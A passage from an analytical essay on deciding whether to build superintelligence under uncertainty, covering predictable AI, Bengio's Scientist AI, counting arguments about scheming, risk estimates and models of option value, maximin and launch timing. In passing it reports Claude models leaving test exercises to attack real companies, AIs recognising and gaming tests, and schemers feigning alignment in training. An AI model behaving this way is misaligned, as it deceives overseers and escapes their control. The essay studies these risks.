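A good predictor lets the owner find what the paper calls the system's validity envelope, the set of conditions in which people can reliably expect it to work. She can then refuse every journey outside it. The table shows the value of doing this over 1,000 journeys, if a success scores 1 point and a crash loses 20. G is an extra system that does better than the others on average, but nobody can predict its failures.

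| System | Journeys driven | Successes | Crashes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, inside its envelope | 625 | 625 | 0 | 625 |
| F | 1,000 | 625 | 375 | −6,875 |
| G | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | −1,100 |

A comes out ahead of G although it completes 275 fewer journeys. The order depends on the penalty for a crash. If the penalty were only 2 points, G would score 700 and beat A. The two tie at 2.75 points, and above 9 points it is better not to use G at all. So predictability should rank above performance where the harm from a failure is large compared with the benefit of a success, as in driving or medicine, but not for a program that suggests rhymes. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also recognises that a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, and so looks for the best balance between predictability and performance.

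This is a good answer to Wolfram for many uses of AI, because the predictor only has to forecast whether an output will be acceptable. In one of the paper's examples, a company asks a language model for a marketing speech. The company wants the wording to surprise people, and needs to predict only that the speech will follow the outline, offend nobody and sell the product.

The method works less well for an agent that acts on its own over a long period. The owner of system A knows that bends and fog matter, and measuring the road doesn't change it. An agent's circumstances vary in ways nobody has listed, and the agent can move itself outside its envelope, as the Claude models did when they left their test exercises for real companies' systems. An agent that recognises tests could also make its envelope look larger than it is.

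### An AI that answers but does not act

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would instead build AI without agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he, Michael Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but has no goals to pursue in it. One part of the system generates theories that could account for the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The more the theories disagree, the less certain the answers should be. Asked whether a new drug damages the liver, a Scientist AI might put the chance at 15%, whereas an agent might order the drug, hire a laboratory and start a trial to find out.

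A Scientist AI would be useful because it could discover things its users could not predict. But they would know that its answer would be a probability, however far its knowledge exceeded theirs.

However, a Scientist AI couldn't take actions such as booking a flight, repairing a program overnight or running its own experiments, so people would have to carry out its suggestions at human speed. This would matter little to a mathematician who wants to know whether a conjecture is true, but it would matter a lot to a company that wants an AI to do the work of its staff.

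Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest recovering some of this ability by using the Scientist AI to guard an ordinary agent. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the system blocks the action if that probability is above a set limit. The limit has to be very low, because small risks add up. If 1,000 agents each take 1,000 actions a day, and the guard permits any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, there could still be almost one serious accident a day on average. A stricter limit would block more harmless actions. The guard also needs a workable definition of harm, a difficulty shared by anyone who tries to prove an AI safe.

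It is also hard to keep a system free of agency. A user could ask the Scientist AI which steps would most likely make him rich, and a short program could carry out each step and ask again. The program and the Scientist AI would together form an agent, even though the Scientist AI still had no goals of its own. The design therefore protects people only if its operators control who may connect it to tools. Training might also produce unintended goals. The proposal tries to avoid this by training the system to explain why people write what they do, rather than to imitate them as a language model does. Developers would still have to check that the finished system had learned to explain the world without acquiring such goals.

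## Whether not knowing the outcome makes a bad outcome likely

Step 4 of the argument for caution is that if people can neither foresee what a superintelligence will do nor count on correcting it, the outcome has a substantial chance of being very bad and irreversible. The symmetry objection is that a future nobody can foresee could as easily be wonderful as terrible, so it gives us as much reason for hope as for fear.

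This objection would support step 4. If a terrible outcome is as likely as a wonderful one, and nothing in between is likely, then each has a 50% chance, and step 4 requires only a substantial chance of a terrible outcome. To deny step 4, a critic has to show that the chance of disaster is low, which takes some knowledge about AI. Defenders of step 4 need knowledge too, because ignorance alone supports a 50% chance no better than a 5% chance.

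### Unknowns that cancel and unknowns that don't

The philosopher Hilary Greaves examined a more general form of the problem in *Cluelessness* (2016). We cannot foresee most consequences of any action. If a man helps an old woman across the road, he slightly delays the people he meets afterwards. As a result, some of them will conceive a different child that day, and one of those children might become a dictator.

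Greaves argues that such effects don't fade with time or cancel each other out. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit of good at random, the total will typically be about 10 units from zero after 100 effects and about 100 units from zero after 10,000. The man can still make a sensible decision, because for every story in which helping the woman leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does, so the possibilities cancel in his expectations even though the actual effects won't. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

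In complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to think an action's unforeseen effects will tend to be good and other reasons to think they will tend to be bad, with no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out mosquito nets. The nets save children's lives, but they also affect population size for generations. There are serious arguments that a larger population is good and that it is bad, and these don't cancel because they aren't symmetrical.

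A decision to build a superintelligence involves complex cluelessness, because the unknowns don't all cancel. They would cancel only if, for every story in which building it leads to disaster, there were an equally plausible story in which not building it leads to the same disaster. That holds for some disasters, since a future dictator could be born either way. But a superintelligence could seize a country's power grid or discover a cure for cancer only if someone builds it.

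Greaves denies that we must give two claims equal probability whenever the arguments between them are inconclusive. She explores the idea that a rational person in this position should have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. For example, someone might think the evidence allows any chance of an AI disaster from 5% to 60%. Not knowing the outcome wouldn't give that person grounds to insist on 50% or to narrow the range.

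### How small a target a good future is

Many people who fear superintelligence answer the symmetry objection by saying that only a small share of possible outcomes are good. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that people value many different things, and that a future missing one of them could lose nearly all its worth. For example, a mind with almost every human value but no dislike of boredom might work out the best possible experience and repeat it until the end of time. He thought more than one omission would be this bad, though not every one.

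His argument applies to a mind with the power to reshape the whole future. A person who never got bored would do little harm, because everyone else would carry on as before. An AI that did only limited jobs, or stopped when people objected, wouldn't need a complete set of human values. The range of values that would lead to a good outcome is therefore small only if the AI gains enormous power and nobody can correct it afterwards.

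MIRI puts less weight on the details of human values. Its researchers argue that people need air, water, sunlight and food, and that an AI could use the same matter and energy for almost any goal. They say an AI that didn't care about people would clear them away as builders clear crabgrass from a construction site. It would also have a reason to get rid of people because they could build a rival superintelligence with different goals. MIRI concludes that most goals an AI might have would be very bad for us.

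Some optimists reply that a superintelligence would gain more by trading with people than by killing them. They cite David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which implies that someone who is better at everything can still gain from trading with someone who is worse. MIRI answers that this doesn't protect the weaker side when the stronger side would gain more by taking over. People stopped trading with horses after the car arrived, and the horses' survival came to depend on how much people cared about them.

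The example of the horses suggests a larger target than Yudkowsky's. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. An AI with the resources of the solar system could leave people all the light that reaches the Earth while giving up almost nothing, so even a slight concern for them might be enough. But it would have to be concern for something people want. An AI whose only goal for humans was to preserve the species might keep a few thousand people in a zoo.

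### Counting the possible outcomes

MIRI calls it a fallacy to assume that good and bad outcomes are equally likely because we don't know the specifics. A lottery ticket can only win or lose, but its chance of winning isn't 50%. MIRI thinks most of the possible outcomes for humanity are bad.

MIRI is right that two possibilities needn't be equally likely. But we know a lottery ticket will probably lose because we know that only a few numbers win and that the machine is equally likely to pick any number. Nobody picks an AI's goals this way. If we don't know what process picks the outcome, we can get almost any probability by changing the list of possibilities. The table shows this for someone who gives every item on the list the same probability.

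| List of possible outcomes | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|
| Good, bad | 1/2 |
| One good outcome, nine bad ones | 1/10 |
| Nine good outcomes, one bad one | 9/10 |

All three rows rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when we have no more reason to expect one than another. In Greaves's example, someone is about to take a book from a shelf. If we know nothing about the books, we might say the chance of a red cover is 1/2, because the cover is either red or not red. Or we might list all n possible colours and say the chance is 1/n. She still thinks the principle works in some cases, such as a coin toss we know nothing else about.

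Even a careful mathematical description of a problem may not settle how likely an outcome is. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), an online post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw a triangle with equal sides inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and then draw a random straight line from one point on the circle to another. What is the chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle?

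- If we choose the two end points at random, it is 1/3.
- If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles, it is 1/2.
- If we choose a random point inside the circle as the middle of the line, it is 1/4.

All three lines are random, so the question has no answer until someone says how the line is chosen. The post argues that the same is true of the probability that a superintelligence will have good goals.

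A reader replied that however we list the possible goals, friendly ones will make up a tiny share unless we deliberately build in information that favours them. The post's author answered that perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs again and again because they are useful. Similarly, developers use training to favour the goals they want. The reader is right that good goals won't arise unless something favours them, but we can't learn how well training does this by counting possible goals.

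### A count that predicts training will fail

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) argue against a counting argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue other goals later. According to the counting argument, an honest AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, but a schemer could have almost any goal, because it would behave well in training whatever it wanted. There are therefore more possible schemers than honest AIs, so training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith set out this argument in a report on scheming, though he finds a looser version more convincing, in which the many ways to become a schemer are only a reason to take the possibility of scheming seriously.

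Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't learn to add. They consider an experiment in which a network learned to add numbers of up to four digits:

1. There are 10,000 such numbers, which makes 100 million possible problems, and the answers range from 0 to 19,998.
2. The network trained on only 992 of these problems.
3. About 10^430,096,561 different tables of answers get all 992 right, because they can give any answers at all to the other problems.
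4. Almost all these tables are wrong about nearly every new problem.
5. If training were equally likely to produce any table that fitted the examples, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems.

Networks trained this way do learn to solve new problems, although they could have learned a bad table instead. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new examples, and these networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on others. Networks trained in the ordinary way reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't infer how likely training is to produce a schemer from the number of possible schemers.

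They also put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That figure doesn't follow from the failure of the counting argument, which only removes one reason to expect scheming. They do offer some evidence about training, such as that networks prefer rules whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply on noticing a subtle sign that it was no longer in a test. But today's models can already recognise tests, so this preference doesn't prevent them from picking up subtle signs.

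Evan Hubinger, now head of alignment science at Anthropic, and several others replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the settings of the network that produce each rule, not the rules themselves. Suppose a program has room for 20 binary digits. A rule that needs only 10 of them leaves the other 10 free, so 2^10 = 1,024 different settings produce it, while a rule that needs all 20 has just one. If we pick a setting at random, we are 1,024 times as likely to get the simpler rule. Addition takes a line or two to write down, but an arbitrary table of answers to all 100 million problems would take about 179 megabytes. So if we count settings, we should expect the network to learn to add.

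Danger can still be likely under this improved count, because the simplest goal that fits the training may not be the one developers want. One reply under the essay adds that almost any long-term goal fits the training if the AI is capable enough to scheme, since it will give the right answers to protect that goal. But scheming takes extra computation, because the AI has to track both the truth and its pretence. If training favours quick solutions, it will also favour honesty to some extent. Nobody yet knows how strongly real training favours scheming or honesty in a highly capable system.

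In one video game, a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and an AI trained to collect it learned to run to the right instead. When researchers moved the coin in a few per cent of the training games, the AI learned to go for the coin. Someone counting possible goals would have expected this small change to fail, because a vast number of strange goals fitted the new games too. The experiment shows that developers can correct a goal when the mistake is visible in training. But this AI was far too simple to scheme, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an AI hides the mistake.

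MIRI relies more on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which once led them to good food and now leads them to junk food. MIRI expects training to give AIs similarly unreliable substitutes for the intended goals. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, objects that their case rests on this kind of analogy and offers no theory that data could refute. The analogy shows that a selection process can produce an agent that wants something other than what it was selected for, but it doesn't show how often training will do so, because developers, unlike evolution, can look for a wrong goal and change the training when they find one.

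### How Irving reaches about 50%

Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026). Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and now holds the same position at Resolution, a nonprofit research organisation. He says the number isn't precise and uses it to express that several of the most fundamental debates about AI's future and safety are unresolved. He bases it on what AI will be able to do, what it will be motivated to do and how people will act.

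Irving is fairly definite about the first of these. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of the essay, an AI would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordination between agents. He thinks companies already train for skills very close to these.

Irving is less sure about motivation. According to the introduction to a podcast interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he thinks companies' plans for aligning AI might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working once models surpass people. Until then, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct its mistakes, but afterwards models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors.

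An unresolved debate can lead to a figure near 50% in a simple way. Suppose someone can't decide between two views of AI, one on which the chance of extinction is 90% and another on which it is 10%. If she thinks each view equally likely to be right, her overall estimate is

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%.

If she thinks the second view is three times as likely as the first, her estimate falls to 30%. She can't infer how likely each view is from the fact that the debate is unresolved, so she has to judge the arguments on each side.

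If extinction requires a capable AI, bad motives and a failed human response, and each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the overall chance is 12.5%. To reach 50%, each would need a chance of about 79%. Irving's estimate is therefore higher than a 50% chance on each question would give, unless there are several separate routes to disaster. It is an informed judgement about AI that nobody could derive from ignorance alone.

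### What researchers' estimates can tell us

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) recounts other prominent estimates that are lower. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has estimated the chance that AI causes extinction at 10% to 20%, though MIRI quotes him as saying in April 2024 that the risk was "more than 50%". Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. MIRI's leaders would say more than 90% if governments don't intervene forcefully. These estimates cover different periods and rest on different assumptions about what people will do, which explains some of the spread but probably not most of it.

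Surveys depend less on who chooses to speak up. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest so far, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction (Henry, *Whatever the Odds*, 2026). About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one.

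The wording of the question affected the answers. The researchers asked one group how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the results suggest that many respondents had no settled estimate and that mentioning loss of control made the danger easier to imagine. Critics also said that the survey's framing tilted towards alarm. About 15% of the people invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer.

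Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI have no sound basis. A car insurer can estimate the chance of an accident from millions of past journeys, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no comparable theory to predict it, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement.

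That judgement is also hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten possible catastrophes a 1% chance when the true chance of each is 0.01%. Her estimates are 100 times too high, but they still imply about a 90% chance that no catastrophe happens. Almost certainly none will, so the outcome is unlikely to reveal her error. Good forecasters also disagree with experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The superforecasters have a better general record, but they were further off than the experts about AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.

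This is a strong objection to treating 5% or 50% as a measurement. It applies equally to low estimates, including Belrose and Pope's 0.1%, so it doesn't support the view that the risk is small. Expert opinion is still some evidence for step 4, because many people who know the field well, including optimists, can't rule out disaster. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, declined to give a number in a lecture in November 2026. Henry reports that Christiano said the danger was "credible and plausible enough" to prepare for, whether its probability was 5%, 50% or 90%.

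### What step 4 needs besides ignorance

To show that an unforeseeable outcome carries a substantial chance of disaster, defenders of step 4 need evidence for three further claims: the AI has a significant chance of acting against people's interests, through a wrong goal or recklessness; it could do irreversible damage; and people have a significant chance of failing to stop it in time. For example, if the AI had a 20% chance of acting against people's interests, a 50% chance of being able to do irreversible damage if it did, and people then had a 50% chance of failing to stop it, the chance of disaster would be 5%.

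The models trained on insecure code and the Claude models that attacked real companies already provide direct evidence for the first claim, though newer Claude models did better. Evidence that an AI is safe is harder to obtain. Henry quotes Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind, as hopeful that such research can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

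The second and third claims depend much more on how capable the AI is and what people let it control. A model that can only answer questions about chess could have terrible goals and do no lasting harm. A superintelligence with such goals and access to laboratories, factories and the internet could do a great deal of harm, and it might anticipate attempts to correct it. Step 4 is therefore much less plausible for an unpredictable system with little power than for a superintelligence with broad powers, where it is plausible because we know something about what such a system could do.

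## When uncertainty is a reason to wait

Even if step 4 is right, and a superintelligence that nobody can predict has a substantial chance of causing an irreversible disaster, it doesn't follow that people should hold back. The same machine might bring enormous benefits, and waiting has disadvantages too. Step 5 depends on a rule for making decisions under uncertainty, and the proposed rules lead to different conclusions.

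The most familiar rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value. Imagine a developer who thinks that building a certain AI has a 95% chance of gaining 100 and a 5% chance of losing 1,000, in whatever units she uses for benefit and harm. Building is then worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45,

and never building is worth 0. She should build, even though she doesn't know what will happen. With these payoffs she should refuse only if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

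### What waiting can buy

This calculation leaves out the option to wait and decide later. Arrow and Fisher argued in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that waiting has a value of its own when an action is irreversible. The economist Claude Henry made the same argument separately that year. Suppose a company wants to build on a wilderness. If it waits and the land turns out to be ordinary, it can still build, but if it builds now and people later discover that the land was precious, nobody can restore it.

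Option value is the value of delaying an irreversible choice until more is known. The OECD uses economists' narrower term, "quasi-option value", and notes that this value exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

Suppose the AI developer can wait a year at a cost of 5, with a chance q that research will reveal whether her AI is the good kind or the disastrous kind. If it does, she builds only the good kind, which is worth 0.95 × 100 = 95 on average. If it doesn't, she builds anyway, for 45. Waiting is worth

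95q + 45(1 − q) − 5 = 40 + 50q,

which is more than 45 if q is greater than 10%. In effect she pays 5 for a chance to avoid the disaster, which costs her 50 on average.

This result depends on irreversibility. If she could switch off a bad AI after losing only 60, building now would be worth 92. Waiting a year for research, even research certain to reveal the answer, would be worth only 90.

The research also has to be able to change her decision. If she learned that the chance of disaster was 6% instead of 5%, she would still build, so the discovery would be worth nothing to her. Tests that a dangerous model could detect and pass would also be worth nothing. If Irving is right that the main disputes about AI won't be settled in time, q may well be below 10%.

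Waiting can also give people time to make the AI safer, even if they don't learn whether the original one was dangerous. If a year of research lowered the chance of disaster from 5% to 4%, building would be worth 56, or 51 after subtracting the loss from waiting.

### When others build anyway

Now suppose a rival may build the same AI during the year, with probability r and with the same odds and payoffs for everyone. If that happens, the developer has paid 5 for nothing. Waiting is worth

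45r + (1 − r)(95q + 45(1 − q)) − 5 = 40 + 50q(1 − r),

so it beats building now only if q(1 − r) is greater than 10%.

| Chance that the rival builds | Chance of learning the answer must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% or more | Not even certainty is enough |

Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something and others also wait. If two developers each have a 50% chance of learning the answer, waiting together is worth 65 to each of them, building is worth 45, and waiting while the other builds is worth 40. Each would prefer to wait if she trusted the other to wait, and a believable promise might be enough to create that trust.

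A promise to wait is not enough if the first to build wins a large private prize, such as a monopoly or a military advantage. Each developer might then prefer to build even if she knew the other would wait. Gollier and Treich (2003) conclude that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks than would be rational for humanity.

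A careless rival makes waiting even worse. If the rival's AI had a 10% chance of disaster, it would be worth −10. With a 50% chance that the rival builds, waiting would be worth at most 37.5, and the careful developer would do better to build first. But most developers probably think of themselves as the careful one. The argument also rests on the assumption that building first stops the rival. If the rival builds anyway, the world faces the risks from both AIs.

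### How the prospect of learning affects caution now

Many decisions about AI are matters of degree, such as how much work to hand over to it this year. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied choices of this kind in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*. In their model, people consume something that may turn out to be toxic, and the harm depends on the total consumed, much as global warming depends on the stock of carbon dioxide in the air. Two societies face the same risk today, but scientists in one will learn more about the harm before the next decision. The question is whether that society should consume less now than the other.

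There are reasons on both sides. People who expect better information can adapt to it later, so they can expect to be better off and have less need to make sacrifices today. But the news may be bad and force them to cut back sharply, and a prudent person prepares for that by consuming less now. Gollier and colleagues prove that the second effect is stronger only if

prudence > 2 × risk aversion.

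If v is the utility a person gets from consumption, her risk aversion, −v″/v′, measures how much she dislikes risk, and her prudence, −v‴/v″, measures how strongly she saves in response to it.

For the utility functions economists use most, the condition holds when relative risk aversion is below 1. Someone whose relative risk aversion is exactly 1 would be equally happy to take or refuse a gamble with even odds of doubling or halving her consumption. So the prospect of learning makes people more cautious today only if they would welcome that gamble. Estimates of relative risk aversion run from 0.1 to 100, so it is unclear whether real people meet the condition.

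Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution when the condition holds. In a simulation with a relative risk aversion of 0.5, better information cut present consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when people could not undo what they had already consumed. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the two effects conflicted, and better information sometimes lowered and sometimes raised consumption.

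Progress in safety research is therefore not always a reason to use less AI today. It isn't a reason to carry on as usual either, because the theorem compares two societies and doesn't determine how cautious either should be. The developer's problem is simpler, since she either builds or doesn't and counts her gains and losses without adjusting them.

### Avoiding the worst case

All these calculations need probabilities, and we may not have enough evidence to estimate them. If the evidence is consistent with any chance of disaster from 5% to 60%, the expected value of building, with the developer's payoffs, could be anywhere from 45 to −560. This is close to what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them.

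Maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad, doesn't need probabilities. The developer's worst result is −1,000 if she builds now, −5 if she waits and builds only after learning that the AI is safe, and 0 if she never builds. A strict follower of maximin would therefore prefer a permanent ban to either building now or pausing.

In *Maximin*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to make people worse off, but he defends it for some catastrophes of unknown probability. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein 2024) starts from the philosopher John Rawls's three conditions for using it: people can't assign reliable probabilities, they care little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and they could hardly accept the worst outcome. Another philosopher,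 Stephen Gardiner, gives the example of a choice between two options, one that will bring you either $100 or a bullet and one that will bring you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should take the second.

Economists often object that maximin is infinitely risk-averse, since a person who followed it would turn down a 99.9999% chance of great wealth because of a 0.0001% chance of something terrible. Sunstein answers that this example includes probabilities, which people under Knightian uncertainty lack. He asks whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and thinks nobody has a basis for choosing.

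AI does not meet Rawls's second condition, because people care a great deal about what they might gain from it. Sunstein accepts that eliminating the worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He would therefore ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. He considers strong precautions reasonable, even if they later prove excessive, when the outcome would be truly catastrophic, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more before acting would be imprudent.

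The more serious objection is that waiting could also end in catastrophe. An engineered plague or a nuclear war might kill everyone in a world without superintelligence, and a superintelligence might have prevented it. If extinction is possible either way, the worst cases are equally bad and maximin gives no guidance. Sunstein (2003) raised a similar objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle, which he called "literally paralyzing" because every choice, including inaction, creates some risk.

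Gardiner would break the tie by counting only realistic threats. But dismissing a threat as unrealistic requires judging how likely it is, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary. Such judgements can also become outdated. Gardiner applied his principle to genetically modified crops, and the social theorist Jon Elster applied maximin to nuclear power. Sunstein, who is sympathetic to both, says these examples now look badly out of date.

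Sunstein (2006) makes a less drastic proposal in an earlier work, *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. When people don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, he suggests that they buy an "option" to prevent it later. A government could do this by keeping a register of the largest data centres, so that it could halt a dangerous project if evidence against it appeared. This would cost far less than a ban, and the government could still stop the project as long as the evidence came in time.

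### Who has to prove what

The precautionary principle also has a weak form. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective precautions against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This only rules out one excuse for doing nothing. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt and his co-author Yampolskiy go much further. They want companies to give "positive proof of safety" before deploying an AI, and they consider merely probable safety unacceptable when the stakes are so high.

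They also argue that the problem of controlling a superintelligence has no solution. If they are right, no company could ever supply the proof they demand, and what they present as a call to pause and think amounts to a permanent ban. Their standard would rule out much more than AI, since they admit that people have only probabilistic confidence even in mathematicians' proofs.

Hunt asked Jan Leike, then head of AI safety at OpenAI, about the problem and reported his answer in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. Leike said that nothing in the real world is perfect, but that some things are good enough and others aren't. Yampolskiy was less absolute than his co-author. He thought safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, and that this could be better than nothing.

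How low the developer must show the risk to be depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. With the payoffs in the example, she would have to show that the chance of disaster is below about 9%. If the loss from a disaster were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, she would have to show that the chance is below 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand tests without a failure would not be enough, because they can't rule out a failure rate of 3 in 10,000.

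There are good reasons to place the burden of proof on developers. They know more about their systems than anyone else and they profit from them, while much of the danger falls on other people. Critics would have to prove that a system was dangerous without having access to it. Drug companies already have to show that a medicine is acceptably safe before they sell it. But they can test a new drug on a few hundred volunteers, and nobody can test a superintelligence that way if its failure could kill everyone. Developers would need other kinds of evidence, and until they found it, the burden of proof would work as a ban. The people who would miss out on the benefits have a legitimate interest in how high the standard is.

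### Bostrom's case against a long delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) rejects Hunt and Yampolskiy's comparison with Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play roulette is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive is on course to die too. Bostrom instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

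His simplest model counts only the years of life that existing people can expect. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, he assumes it will keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

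which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Most people would not accept the gamble behind the first figure. A person with 40 years to live would have to be willing to give up those years for a 4% chance of living 1,400 years and a 96% chance of dying today. Bostrom recognises that few people would stake their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years, and he also tries models in which later years count for less.

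He then lets people wait while research makes the AI safer. In each year of delay, 2.5% of the population dies and the risk of disaster falls by a fixed percentage. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is still about 19%. Waiting another year would then reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die in that year who would otherwise have gone on to live 1,400 years.

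The table gives the best delay in several cases. In the last column, people care less about the future and discount it at 3% a year.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 50%, with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No delay | No delay | Never launch |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
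| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

When safety research makes good progress, the recommended delay is short and discounting hardly changes it. When progress is slow, an ordinary discount rate can change the recommendation from "launch now" to "never launch", so the model's recommendation is firm only for people who already expect safety research to go well.

Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have a finished system to study. In a more detailed model, safety improves very quickly for about four months after the system exists, more slowly for another year, and then more slowly still. The best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before launching it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

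He also adds safety tests, so that people launch sooner if the system passes and wait longer if it fails. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. The tests give waiting an option value that depends on how good they are. In his model, a system with an 80% chance of causing disaster fails each test 80% of the time, but a real system that recognised the tests might pass them all. The model also assumes that a finished superintelligence does no harm until people launch it, whereas the Claude models that attacked real companies did so during tests.

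The most important assumption in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that only people alive today matter. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, and Bostrom cites his own 2003 work, which found that very long delays could be worthwhile if those generations count. One reader complained that few people would realise how much the paper's conclusion depends on such assumptions, and was told that the title already states them. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

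Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but he lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, drive the work into secret military projects, let computing power build up so that progress is explosive when the pause ends, or never end. He is most comfortable with a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he says that current leads are only a few months.

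### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Americans' choices about risky jobs and safety suggest that they value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times an average person's annual consumption. A 1% chance of losing that value is an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so the AI is worth using. If the yearly risk were 2%, the expected loss would be 12%, and it would be better never to start using it.

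As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop using the AI. How soon depends on their relative risk aversion, which also appears in Gollier and colleagues' theorem. If their relative risk aversion is 1, they should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. Jones says he made up the yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off.

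In his second model, the risk of extinction occurs only once, at the start. The table shows the highest risk worth taking for 10% growth, with and without a medical benefit that raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Relative risk aversion | Growth only | Growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

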